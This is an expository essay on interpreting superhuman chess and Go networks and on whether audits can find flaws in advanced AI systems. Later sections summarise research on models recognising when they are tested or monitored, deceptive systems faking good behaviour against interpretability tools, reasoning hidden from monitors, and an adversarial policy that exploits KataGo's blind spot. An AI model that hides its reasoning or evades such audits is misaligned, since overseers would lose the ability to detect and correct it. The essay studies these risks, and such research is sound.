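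That habit alone could produce a similar result. Suppose a player narrows each position down to three moves, and AlphaZero's choice is always among them but is never the most natural one. A player who rejected the natural move and guessed between the other two would score 50% without understanding any concept, close to the grandmasters' 47%. This example is hypothetical, but it shows why the study needed a control. Because each grandmaster studied different concepts, the researchers could have added puzzles on another player's concepts to the last phase. An equal improvement on those would have suggested a general change in approach.

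Players solve different puzzles before and after the teaching, so they cannot simply remember the answers. This adds noise because one set may happen to be easier, even though random assignment favours neither phase on average.

Scoring by agreement with AlphaZero has the same weakness here as with the student networks, since players get credit for copying its mistakes but not for finding equally good alternatives to its moves. Another strong engine could have checked both cases.

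When a grandmaster chooses the same move as AlphaZero, the match doesn't show why the player chose it. The players' written comments are more informative. In one puzzle, a grandmaster explained that AlphaZero's queen move to d2 kept a knight out of e4, protected f4 and prepared a later pawn advance to b4. The explanation is sensible, but the player gave it after seeing AlphaZero's analysis.

A stronger test would include positions that resemble the examples but in which the concept's move is bad. A player who understood why the pawn on h6 matters should not play the bishop to g5 when Black's king is safe on the other side of the board, but one who had only learned to prefer surprising moves might.

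### What Go players took up after AlphaGo

Professional Go provides far more data, because players began studying superhuman programs on their own. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They used KataGo to compare the winning chances after each human move with those after the program's best move, counting only the first 60 moves of each game. Decision quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after AlphaGo's 2016 victory and the release of other strong programs.

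The researchers also found the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves new to the records. These novel moves began to occur earlier in the game. To see whether their quality changed too, Shin and colleagues fitted the model

$$Q = \beta_1 A + \beta_2 N + \beta_3 A N + \text{controls}$$

Here $Q$ is the quality of a move, $A$ is 1 for games after the arrival of superhuman programs, and $N$ is 1 for the novel move in each game. The estimates of 0.598, −0.608 and 0.515 give the following averages, relative to other moves before the change:

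| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.61 | 0.50 |
| Other moves | 0 | 0.60 |

Leaving known paths used to cost players some quality, and this cost has now almost disappeared.

Players might have improved just by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory wouldn't help. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the other 60% also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, even though 99% of opening sequences are already new by move 21. So did replies made just after an opponent departed from the program's best line.

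This is good evidence that players learned something they could apply to new positions, but it does not show how well they understood it. A player could adopt a rule of thumb, such as invading a corner early, and benefit from it in thousands of unfamiliar games without knowing why it works.

Some of what players took up is easy to identify. During its 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games, rediscovered the corner sequences people play, called *joseki*, and then replaced some of them with its own. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, says in an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* that top players now study those new sequences and treat them as the norm. He also says that the idea behind move 37, pressing an opponent's stone from above on the fifth line, is now part of Go knowledge. This seems to conflict with Kim's remark that players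 can't generalise the move, but both may be right, because players can accept a type of move as reasonable without being able to say when it is best.

### Access to the program's analysis

AlphaGo's published games showed professionals only its moves. From October 2017, open-source programs also let them see the analysis behind a move. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) uses that difference to study 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. Their play came closer to the programs' level only after the analysis became available, and the paper concludes that explainability matters for human learning.

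A natural experiment makes it more likely that access caused the improvement. The review *Computers and chess masters* reports that Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the open-source programs, did not improve significantly, while comparable players with access did. It also reports larger gains among younger players.

However, these programs are "explainable" only in a limited sense. They display candidate moves, estimated winning chances and likely continuations, but not which concepts in the network led to a move. Players with access could also ask about any position and get an immediate answer, which is a great advantage even without explanations. The grandmasters in the chess study couldn't do this, so their results may understate what people can learn from AlphaZero.

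Human players have improved but are still much weaker than the programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the highest human Elo rating below 3,900 and AlphaGo Zero's at 5,185. If the two ratings were on the same scale, a human rated 3,900 would be expected to win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

### Complexity in professional Go

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked for a change in style rather than quality. Their measure of "strategic tension" is high when many parts of the board depend on one another. They treated groups of stones and contested areas as nodes in a network and used KataGo to predict who would own each part of the board. They then placed an extra stone at random and gave stronger links to places whose predictions changed together, adjusting for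 their distance and size.

Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths. Two places joined by a link of strength 0.1 have a tension of 0.1. Three places joined in a chain by links of the same strength have a tension of 0.14, or 0.2 if all three are linked to one another. Tension therefore increases when one move can affect several unsettled fights at once.

In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its earlier level. It is now slightly lower than in games Leela Zero plays against itself. Better play in general can't easily explain the rise, because tension is lower in games between stronger human players. Beginners create a lot of it through disorderly local fighting.

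The title claims more than the evidence supports. The rise started eight years before AlphaGo, when programs were still much weaker than professionals. Cerioli and colleagues connect its start to those early programs, but they have no comparison group without access to them. Fashions in professional play could have changed for other reasons. The sharp increase after 2016 fits AI influence better.

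The study does give evidence that professionals did not just copy where a mixed group of tournament programs tends to put stones. Since 2016, professionals have tended to play a little nearer to the last move and to the centre of the board, and more of their moves touch an enemy stone. Compared with humans, the programs play farther from the last move and from the centre, and fewer of their moves touch an enemy stone.

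Human players may have learned to enter complicated positions without learning to handle them as the programs do. In balanced games, human error rates rise steadily through the late middlegame, while the tournament programs' error rates seem to stay low. Cerioli and colleagues also warn that learners may passively copy a program's output unless their training makes them do the reasoning themselves.

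### New words for machine concepts

Chess and Go players learned mainly from moves and variations. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words for machine concepts, since people usually share complex ideas through words. They argue that a useful word is precise enough to convey information and general enough to apply in many situations. A chess player can say "fork" without listing the squares involved, and can combine the word with others to describe a plan.

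A new word might also keep people from assuming that a network's concept matches the human one. They will assume this if researchers find a part of a network that responds to king safety and call it "king safety". Calling it "king safety, machine version" would remind them to look for differences, such as those in Stockfish's network.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be able to describe anything if the description is long enough, but they consider long descriptions impractical, since people could hardly discuss houses if they had to define one every time. They also concede that having a word for a concept is different from understanding it. Schut's concept vectors already have labels in the researchers' files, and these labels don't help anyone find a move. To be useful, a new chess word would need enough examples for two grandmasters to apply it independently to the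 same new positions.

The grandmaster study had no control group, and scores did not rise for five of the 13 concepts. It is therefore too weak to show that the concepts were alien but learnable, which is what the proposal cites it to prove.

### Teaching a word to a language model

Later experiments taught new words to a language model, in which researchers can measure each word's effect. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added one word at a time to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model. They trained only the numbers that represent the new word. Each training example used the word to request an answer and supplied one with a chosen property, such as being a single sentence.

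The researchers then asked the model to describe the word or list synonyms for it. To test a description, they put it into the request in place of the new word and measured how much of the intended effect it produced:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{score with description} - \text{ordinary score}}{\text{score of training examples} - \text{ordinary score}}$$

They call this plug-in evaluation. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

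| Property | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| Single-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average of all seven properties | 92 | 83 | 39 |

The model can often, but not always, describe a word that it learned only from examples. It used "like" as often as the word appeared in its training examples, but its description of this simple pattern produced only a third of the effect.

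Some descriptions worked for the model but would mislead a person. When the researchers asked for synonyms of the single-sentence word, one suggestion was "lack". Asking Gemma for a "lack answer" cut the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the intended effect. The same request cut the median response from 37 sentences to 4 in Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model that had never been trained on the new word. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because they have a consistent meaning for the models that people wouldn't guess.

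An auditor who asked a model to explain an unfamiliar concept could therefore get a plain English answer that means something else to the model. Plug-in evaluation wouldn't reveal the problem, since "lack" does produce shorter answers. The auditor would also have to check whether people who read the description can predict the model's behaviour. The researchers chose all seven properties in advance, and a concept that came from the machine, as AlphaZero's did, is likely to be harder to describe.

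### Chess programs that explain their moves

A chess network doesn't produce language, so people can't ask it about its concepts. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a language model with about three billion parameters to a Leela network, adding layers that let the language model read Leela's activations at every depth. They trained these layers with questions about the board, such as which pieces can give check, both in the current position and after a given sequence of moves.

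The combined system, QUEEN, then learned to write explanations, starting with examples from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. In each later round, it analysed the positions after its most promising moves, combined the results into an explanation of the original position and learned to produce that explanation directly. This resembles AlphaZero's training, with text in place of move probabilities. After seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated rating had risen from 1782 to 2697. GPT-5.6 Sol's was 2071, and the median Lichess blitz rating for grandmasters is 2730.

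Bhaskar and colleagues judge the explanations by how strong the recommended moves are, whether the supporting line solves tactical puzzles, and how coherent language models rate the explanations to be. These are reasonable measures for a chess teacher, but none tests faithfulness, meaning whether the stated reasons actually produced the move. QUEEN also chooses its own moves, so even a faithful explanation would be about the combined system rather than Leela's policy.

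In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) test whether an explanation identifies something that generalises, and they say explicitly that their score does not test whether it reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. They give a language model eight positions, four that follow a good move and four that follow a worse one, and the model writes its explanation as a short program that returns true or false for a board. They then run the program on 24 new positions. Eight keep the advantage, eight follow the worse move, and eight resemble the good positions but have lost the advantage after a later mistake. The score is the program's lowest accuracy on any of the three groups.

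This catches superficial explanations. "Black has a pawn on d6" may separate the first eight boards perfectly, but the explanation fails if the pawn is still there after the advantage is gone. When prompted directly, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 6.2%. Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, first has the model build a collection of general motifs and test them on 200,000 positions. That raised the scores to 29.6% for Fable 5 and 20.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

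The scores are useful for comparing methods but hard to interpret on their own. Under the scoring rule, a program that tossed a coin for each board would average about 35%, which is above the best result. Real motifs tend to be right or wrong about many similar boards at once, so their lowest accuracy is often close to zero. But Press and Golubev find that higher-scoring sets of motifs agree more often with Stockfish about which continuation is better.

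Fifteen titled players also chose between BinProp's explanations and those from direct prompting. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 responses, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the preference could be due to chance. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time. Expert opinion is evidently a weak check even on whether an explanation generalises, and faithfulness is harder to judge from the outside.

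Researchers could test QUEEN's faithfulness by intervening on its activations. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6, they could replace Leela's activations on h4, where the rook will later give checkmate. If QUEEN then stopped recommending the sacrifice and no longer mentioned the rook, this would be evidence that its explanation depends on the same information as its move. If it stopped recommending the sacrifice but still described the checkmate, the explanation would describe the chess correctly but misstate why QUEEN had recommended the move.

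## Whether an auditor must understand what the system knows

A faithful explanation of the knight sacrifice would still cover only one move. An auditor has to decide whether people can rely on the whole system, and some of what it represents may have no explanation that a person could follow. A pessimistic argument starts from that possibility:

1. A system far above human skill represents much that humans have no concepts for.
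2. Interpretability explains a system in human concepts.
3. What matters for safety may lie in the part that remains unexplained.
4. Therefore, interpretability cannot clear such a system.

Clearing a system means establishing that it has no dangerous flaw or aim. Under this argument, an auditor may still find a flaw in the part of the system that people can interpret, and other methods, such as behavioural tests, may provide some assurance.

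### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, a pioneer of reverse-engineering neural networks, once drew a curve of how easy networks are to interpret as they get stronger. Evan Hubinger describes it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a post that grew out of conversations with Olah but gives Hubinger's own interpretation of them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.)

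The interpretability curve starts high because anyone can read the few coefficients of a very simple model, such as a linear regression. It then drops because, Olah theorizes, somewhat stronger models lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and use confused ones instead. With more capacity, the concepts become clearer and the curve rises again. For example, InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, is easier to interpret than AlexNet, from 2012. Around human level the curve drops again, as models start to use concepts that are "still crisp but now quite alien".

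In a comment on the post *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, Olah later warned people not to take the curve too seriously, explaining that it came from a talk in about 2017 and expressed a vague intuition. The evidence is a handful of informal observations. A network that reads handwritten digits is easy to understand with no hidden layer and very hard to understand with one. Large convolutional networks for such simple images are perhaps slightly easier, and AlexNet and InceptionV1 are easier still. None of these networks is far better than people at recognising images, so they provide no evidence for the second decline, which is what matters to the pessimistic argument.

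Even the earlier rise in interpretability may have other causes. Olah suggests that larger networks may use less superposition, that networks trained on harder data may memorise fewer quirks, or that the pattern may be peculiar to image models. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, objects in the same discussion that language models behave differently, since tiny transformers are fairly easy to interpret and large ones are harder. Another participant links to research finding that scale alone did not make vision models more interpretable.

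It is also unclear what the curve should measure. One participant proposes measuring the total amount of ability that people can understand, rather than the share. Suppose researchers understand all 10 abilities of a small network and 200 of the 1,000 abilities of a large one. The amount they understand is twenty times greater for the large network, but the share drops from 100% to 20%. A scientist might care more about the amount, but an auditor who wants to clear the system needs the share.

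Researchers can train game networks far past human level, so they could provide the missing evidence. The results so far loosely fit the curve. Among networks that imitate people, many concepts become easier to decode as skill rises. In AlphaZero, Stockfish's scores for threats and material become harder to decode late in training, though not necessarily because AlphaZero's concepts became foreign to people.

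The curve also predicts concepts that are both precise and foreign. The "dense" unreadable features in BT4 are poor candidates, because a precise concept would normally be active in fewer positions. The vectors that Schut and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero are better candidates, because a weaker network could learn from examples of them, but nobody has shown that they are precise.

One could test the curve directly by splitting one program's activations into features at a dozen stages of training, from beginner to superhuman. Strong players would then rate the features without knowing which stage they came from. Ratings that rose and then fell, even for features that reliably affect the program's play, would support the curve.

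### Concepts that the world favours

The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect less divergence. It holds that basic features of the world lead almost any learner to similar concepts. For example, anyone who has to predict what happens in a forest would benefit from a concept of a tree. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* associates the hypothesis with a research agenda by John Wentworth.

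Olah's research on image models gives it some support. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), he says that the same features, and often the same connections between them, form in networks with different designs and training data. Some of these features resemble ones found in human brains. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, has a neuron that responds to photos of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name. Neuroscientists had already found human neurons that respond in this way to a particular actor.

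AlphaZero learned without human data, yet its values for the chess pieces came close to the ones beginners learn. Human concepts also developed in much the same way in two separate training runs. In a game, the rules, rather than the world, make certain patterns useful to anyone who wants to win.

However, the hypothesis doesn't imply that machines will use only human concepts, because the concepts that fit the world best may include some that people haven't reached yet. Philosophers call concepts that exist independently of human goals natural kinds, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) gives the chemical elements as a standard example. Oxygen was already a natural kind before any chemist described it. Two superhuman networks might therefore share concepts that no person has. McGrath and colleagues' comparison of two AlphaZero networks can't show this,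 because they probed both for human concepts.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* expects the answer to depend on the type of concept. For everyday objects, it predicts that AGI's concepts will differ little from ours, since there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use. It considers new concepts very likely in physics and mathematics, where people have repeatedly replaced their own concepts with better ones. Chess concepts belong to a third type, specialised concepts that people invent for a purpose, as nobody would think of a piece of wood as a pawn without the game.

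According to the essay, a general AI system is likely to form many specialised concepts in areas that people haven't thought about. If so, the AlphaZero results may be too reassuring, because people had already studied the same problem for centuries, with the same rules and the same aim. In a new field, there would be no human tradition for a system's concepts to overlap with.

### Whether human vocabulary can keep up

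*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By that definition, the set of human concepts changes over time. Nobody had the concept of a smartphone a century ago, and people 100,000 years ago probably had detailed ideas about hunting that nobody understands today. A concept that only a machine has would become human once a grandmaster could use it and explain it to another.

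Kim's argument in *Alignment and Interpretability* depends on people being able to learn new concepts. Kim's example is the Korean word *jeong*, a feeling between liking and love that is never romantic and develops only over time. Someone from another country can learn what it means, but has to learn a good deal about Korean culture first. Kim argues that if people and machines had the same concepts, aligning AI systems with human values would be easier, because people could state a value and concentrate on the technical problem. Because their concepts differ, people have to expand what they know. Kim's evidence that people can do this is the grandmaster study, which is too weak to establish it.

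*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* offers a less hopeful comparison. A modern physicist who arrived in the year 500 with some electronics would probably have great difficulty explaining how they worked, because the listeners would lack the necessary concepts. But students now learn those concepts in a few years, so the difficulty comes largely from how much people have to learn and in what order.

The amount to understand could be enormous for a large AI model. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company's researchers found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized language model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. At one minute per feature and 2,000 hours a year, one person would need 250 years to study 30 million features and more than 8,000 years to study a billion. A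 concept like the ones the grandmasters studied would take far longer than a minute.

Hubinger reports that Olah thinks a complete explanation is possible with enough effort. Olah imagines turning a network into readable computer code, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel. In *Interpretability* (2021), Olah describes how researchers could check such an explanation by induction. They start with a theory of what every feature represents. For each feature, they assume the theories about the previous layer are correct and check that the network's weights combine those earlier features into the one the theory describes. If every check succeeds, the explanation holds from input to output.

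Olah acknowledges that this relies heavily on the assumption that humans can understand every feature. A few exceptions could do a lot of damage. Suppose people understand 95% of the features in one layer, and each feature in the next layer depends on 10 of them at random. The share of features in the next layer with only understood inputs is then

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

If each feature in the next layer depends on 10 of those, the share that people can trace back completely is $0.60^{10}$, or less than 1%. The share may be higher in real networks, because some inputs have little effect and related features tend to depend on one another. Still, even a small set of concepts unique to the machine could leave gaps in the explanation of much of the network.

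Hubinger suggests that the second decline in Olah's curve may result from relying on a human overseer. An "amplified" overseer, such as a person with AI assistants, might keep interpretability from declining or even improve it. Explanations would then no longer be limited to one person's vocabulary, but the person would have to trust the assistants' reports about concepts that no human could check directly.

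### Looking for a few properties

An auditor may not need to understand most of what a system knows. A club player can tell that a chess program is playing to win without understanding its queen sacrifices. People already have concepts for aims, lies and manipulation, and an auditor who can find these in the network does not need to understand the rest.

The most ambitious goal Olah describes in the 80,000 Hours interview is to understand everything in a powerful AI system. A more modest goal is to understand only its social reasoning, well enough to tell whether the system is manipulating someone at that moment. Failing that, researchers might catch problems with some probability, which would give the developers a chance to start over.

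A simple calculation shows what this last goal could achieve. Let $p$ be the probability that a system has a dangerous flaw before the audit, and $d$ the probability that the audit finds the flaw if there is one. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability of a flaw after a clean result is

$$\frac{p\,(1-d)}{1-p\,d}$$

If the prior probability of a flaw is 10%, a clean result from an audit that detects half of all flaws lowers it to about 5.3%. A clean result from an audit that detects 90% lowers it to 1.1%. Partial understanding is therefore useful. But if one flaw in five depends on concepts that people can't read, and the audit finds none of those, then $d$ can't exceed 80% and the probability can't fall below about 2.2%, however well the auditor understands the rest. The strength of this pessimistic argument depends on how common such flaws are. Nobody knows, and results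 from chess and Go don't provide an estimate.

Auditors also need careful definitions of familiar properties such as deception. In *Interpretability*, Olah suggests that a model might count as deceptive if it internally represents a statement as false and produces it anyway. The nearest equivalent in chess would be to rank the best move first internally and then play a different one. Leela does this in thousands of forgotten puzzles, so it would count as deceptive even though it has nobody to deceive. Olah's stronger version also requires the model to represent another participant whom it is trying to persuade. That would exclude Leela, but an auditor would have to find a representation of the participant and an aim to persuade them, as well as a mismatch between layers.

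Olah also explains why searching for chosen properties may be insufficient. A *known* safety problem is one that developers can easily anticipate or observe in the model's behaviour, so they can test for it and try to correct it with human feedback. An *unknown* safety problem is one that nobody thought to test for. Engineers catch many unexpected problems in ordinary software by reading the code, and Olah wants interpretability to make this possible for neural networks. An auditor who looks only for properties on a list would give up much of that benefit.

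For example, researchers who examined CLIP found neurons related to pregnancy, parental status, mental health and other personal characteristics. They could also see some questionable uses of these neurons, such as one for Asian culture that increased the probability of the phrase "I feel pressured". Research on bias has tended to focus on a few categories, such as race and gender, so a standard test might not have covered the others.

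But everyone has a concept of pregnancy. A problem can be unexpected without being hard to express, and the pessimistic argument is strongest when it is both:

| | People have a concept for it | People have no concept for it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is looking for it | A suspected preference for keeping the queen | An unexplained pattern that improves a Go program's predictions |
| Nobody is looking for it | CLIP's use of pregnancy or parental status | A harmful effect of a machine-unique concept |

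Research on chess and Go has not yet produced a clear example of the bottom-right case.

The harm would usually be easier to describe than its cause. Any chess player can recognise checkmate, even if the plan that led to it made no sense at the time. An auditor might therefore ignore the system's reasons for a plan and examine the outcome the system predicts. That requires a reliable way to extract that prediction and understand it.

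### Translating what the machine represents

The kinds of things in terms of which a system represents its world are called its ontology. Ontology identification is the problem of working out which of its representations correspond to the things people ask about. (Usage varies. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* calls this problem ontology specification and uses "ontology identification" for building a system with a chosen ontology.)

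A translation can pass every available test and still be wrong. Suppose researchers train a translator to read a chess network's activations and answer "Is White's king safe?" They have 1,000 positions labelled by a grandmaster. The network and the grandmaster agree on 970, and the network is right about the other 30.

Training could produce a direct translator, which reports what the network represents, or a human simulator, which predicts what the grandmaster would say. The direct translator would match 97% of the grandmaster's labels and the simulator 100%, so training would favour the simulator. But the simulator is useless in the positions where the network represents something the grandmaster doesn't know. An auditor would see excellent accuracy but learn only what the grandmaster would say.

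Ordinary probes have a milder form of this problem. Stockfish's network seems to evaluate king safety better than the old handwritten formula. A probe trained to predict the formula's scores is marked wrong whenever it matches the network's better evaluation instead, so training pushes it toward reproducing the formula's mistakes.

A translator could also link the question to the wrong representation. For example, it might answer that the king is safe whenever the king has castled, which would often be correct. More labelled positions would expose that shortcut only if some of them showed a castled king in danger and the grandmaster could recognise the danger.

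In chess, researchers can solve much of the problem by taking labels from a deep search instead of a grandmaster. If the search were correct on all 1,000 positions, the direct translator would score 100% and the simulator 97%, so training would favour the translator. An auditor of the most capable system in another field has no equivalent source of labels.

Researchers could also intervene on the activations. The translation would be more credible if changing the supposed representation of king safety altered both the translator's answer and the network's move in the expected way. Alternatively, they could identify the concept while the network was still weaker than the people labelling the positions, then track how it changed as the network improved. This would require saved versions of the network from different stages of training, such as McGrath and colleagues' versions of AlphaZero.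 It would work only if the concept changed gradually. If the network replaced it with something quite different, the early translation would no longer apply.

### How far the chess results transfer

In a post about the look-ahead study, Jenner, one of its co-authors, calls the results "only mildly useful for AI safety", while noting that the other co-authors might disagree. The team found good evidence that Leela looks ahead but learned little about how it does so. Jenner knows of no compelling safety use for such a vague, high-level understanding. An auditor who needs to find a particular part of a network may be able to do so with a probe, without understanding the algorithm.

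Jenner also points out that the usual worry about learned search concerns systems that represent their goal explicitly and compactly, so that someone could in principle replace the goal and leave the search intact. Jenner thinks Leela is unlikely to be such a system, because it could search with chess-specific heuristics without explicitly representing the aim of winning.

Auditing a system by finding its aim may be difficult because the aim may not exist as a separate component. Researchers know that Leela's training rewarded winning, but they might look for that aim inside the policy network and find nothing. The value head predicts the game's result, but that doesn't show that the policy uses the prediction to choose a move. In a general AI system, the auditor is also trying to discover what the aim is, and failing to find a dangerous aim as a separate component would be weak evidence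 that the system doesn't pursue one.

A chess network also has no model of its auditor. Its input is a board, which doesn't show whether the position comes from a tournament or an experiment. Nanda says in an interview with 80,000 Hours that language models, in contrast, know what they are and that someone is probably monitoring their written reasoning. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he names research on Claude Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness, meaning its recognition that someone is testing it, as an important influence. Hubinger says that Olah's case for audits assumes the AI isn't actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools.

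Chess is an easy test in one respect, because the network can't hide anything. If a method misses a flaw in such a network, there is little reason to trust it with a system that can hide things. Success in chess is less informative than failure. But a chess network's knowledge may be harder to describe in human concepts than a language model's, because AlphaZero never encountered human language. A language model learns from human text and may acquire many human concepts from it, and an auditor can at least ask it questions.

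Some researchers think more will transfer. Kim hopes people will also learn from machines in medicine and science. This hope concerns the general approach, since specific chess concepts won't apply in those fields. Olah's finding that the same features recur in different networks suggests broader transfer, but his examples come from image models that learned about the same visible world.

For transfer to other systems, Jenner suggests using a weaker model to filter out easy cases, which focused the experiments on what made Leela stronger. An auditor could do the same for a new AI model, using an older one that people understand fairly well. In *Interpretability*, Olah proposes a related method, model diffing, in which researchers compare the mechanisms of two models and examine only the differences for safety problems. Both methods would reduce the unfamiliar material to examine, but they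 would miss any flaw the two models share.

### How much assurance researchers expect

In 2025, Amodei was willing to bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. He compared the goal to an MRI scan. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect "most model problems" by 2027. That would be a major achievement, but detecting most problems is well short of showing that a system has none.

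Nanda once held a similar view but now rejects it. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) argues that no current line of research will produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems. Nanda loosely defines "highly reliable" as having a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome. Nanda agrees with advocates of interpretability that a deceptive system could fake good behaviour, but argues that they don't apply the same scepticism to their own tools. Superposition and reconstruction errors could hide a problem even if the system didn't try to hide it.

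Nanda recommends combining interpretability with other safeguards because different methods may make different mistakes. If one check misses 20% of problems and another misses 30%, together they miss only 6% when their errors are independent, but could miss as many as 20% when they fail on the same problems. A concept unique to the machine might cause both checks to fail, since people would neither recognise it in the activations nor know which behaviour to test.

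The comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* discuss how much of a model people would have to understand to show that it isn't deceptive. One proposal is to run only the part that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of a model, they could leave out the rest, along with any deception it contained. A sceptical reply is that existing explanations typically account for perhaps 20–50% of the small parts of a model they address.

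Another reply is that sparse autoencoder features can carry information missing from their labels. In BT4, for example, the exact strength of a feature for queen trades might also encode something else about the position, and a program rebuilt from the labelled features would still use that information. People might therefore not understand the rebuilt program even if every feature had a label. Many features that make sense individually could also combine in unexpected ways.

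Two leading interpretability teams have since moved away from seeking complete explanations. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more direct work on safety problems, with empirical measures of progress. Wiblin writes in his introduction to the interview with Nanda that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead", because Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

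*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic. The team's main long-term goal had been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour after it occurs.

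Lindsey argues that looking inside models is becoming more important because their written reasoning may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. So the teams' reduced ambition doesn't mean they consider interpretability less necessary.

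Both teams have in effect chosen to look for properties that people can state. Their choices reflect what they expect to be useful soon, not proof that a complete explanation is impossible. Nanda makes one exception to the pessimism about superintelligence. Large numbers of AIs doing research might make unexpected breakthroughs or inspect every feature in detail, so that human labour would no longer be the limit, though people would still have to decide whether to believe the AIs' reports.

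## How an audit could be scored

People will have to decide how far to trust an audit, whether humans or AIs carried it out. The most direct test is to have the auditors examine a system whose flaws someone else knows, record their conclusions, and then compare those conclusions with the known flaws.

### Explanations without predictions

In most research on chess and Go networks, the researchers explain something they already knew to look for. Jenner and colleagues write that they know what reasoning to look for in a chess network because people also design chess engines by hand. For *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du chose the ladder because it is a narrow task that a simple algorithm can solve. McGrath and colleagues started from a list of human concepts. Sandmann and colleagues did find a flaw by inspection, the forgotten puzzles, but they already knew from the published solutions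 which puzzles Leela got wrong, and an auditor has no such list.

None of these studies scored anyone's advance predictions of a network's mistakes. It is easy to fit an explanation to known results, so the account of the missed mate with the pawn on g2 would be more convincing if someone had used it to predict other mates that BT4 misses before running the network on them.

### Looped groups in Go

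KataGo and other superhuman Go programs misjudge large groups of stones that loop back on themselves, rating such a group as safe when the opponent is about to capture it. Someone who has played for a few months could often save the group.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to exploit a fixed copy of KataGo, using only the network's outputs. The opponent loses to amateurs, but it won 97% of its games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. The researchers hadn't known about the weakness it exploited before they trained it.

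The researchers then looked for the cause. They took positions with a looped group and broke the loop by swapping the colours of one or two stones. This hardly changed the score or the best moves, but KataGo's evaluation often changed dramatically. The activations for the original and altered positions were fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. The same channels differed between this network and a later version that had trained on looped groups. When the loop was already broken and the researchers changed an irrelevant stone, these channels didn't change.

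This narrows the search but doesn't establish the cause. The later version's activations begin to diverge several layers earlier, so Wang and colleagues caution that layer 26 may only be where the effect is strongest. They suggest intervening on these channels next, and activation patching would be a natural choice. If copying the channels' values from the broken loop into the intact one corrected its evaluation, that would show that the channels carry the error, even if it starts elsewhere.

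David Wu, who created KataGo, has proposed a mechanism. To judge whether a group is safe, a player counts its liberties (the empty points next to it) and its eyes (empty points it encloses). A group with two eyes can't be captured. Posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu suggests that the network in effect counts liberties and eyes along the group in every direction until it reaches the ends. A group that forms a loop has no ends, so the network counts the same ones repeatedly. In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu was more than 70% confident that this was roughly right, and blamed the combination of convolutional networks and a lack of examples.

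Later work counts against the part about convolutional networks. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) built a strong Go program around a transformer, in which information can pass between any two points in one layer. It still lost 78% of its games to an adapted version of the attack. The researchers now suspect self-play, since a program that plays only itself rarely has its blind spots exploited. Nobody seems to have located the cause of the mistake. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says people still aren't entirely sure why networks make it.

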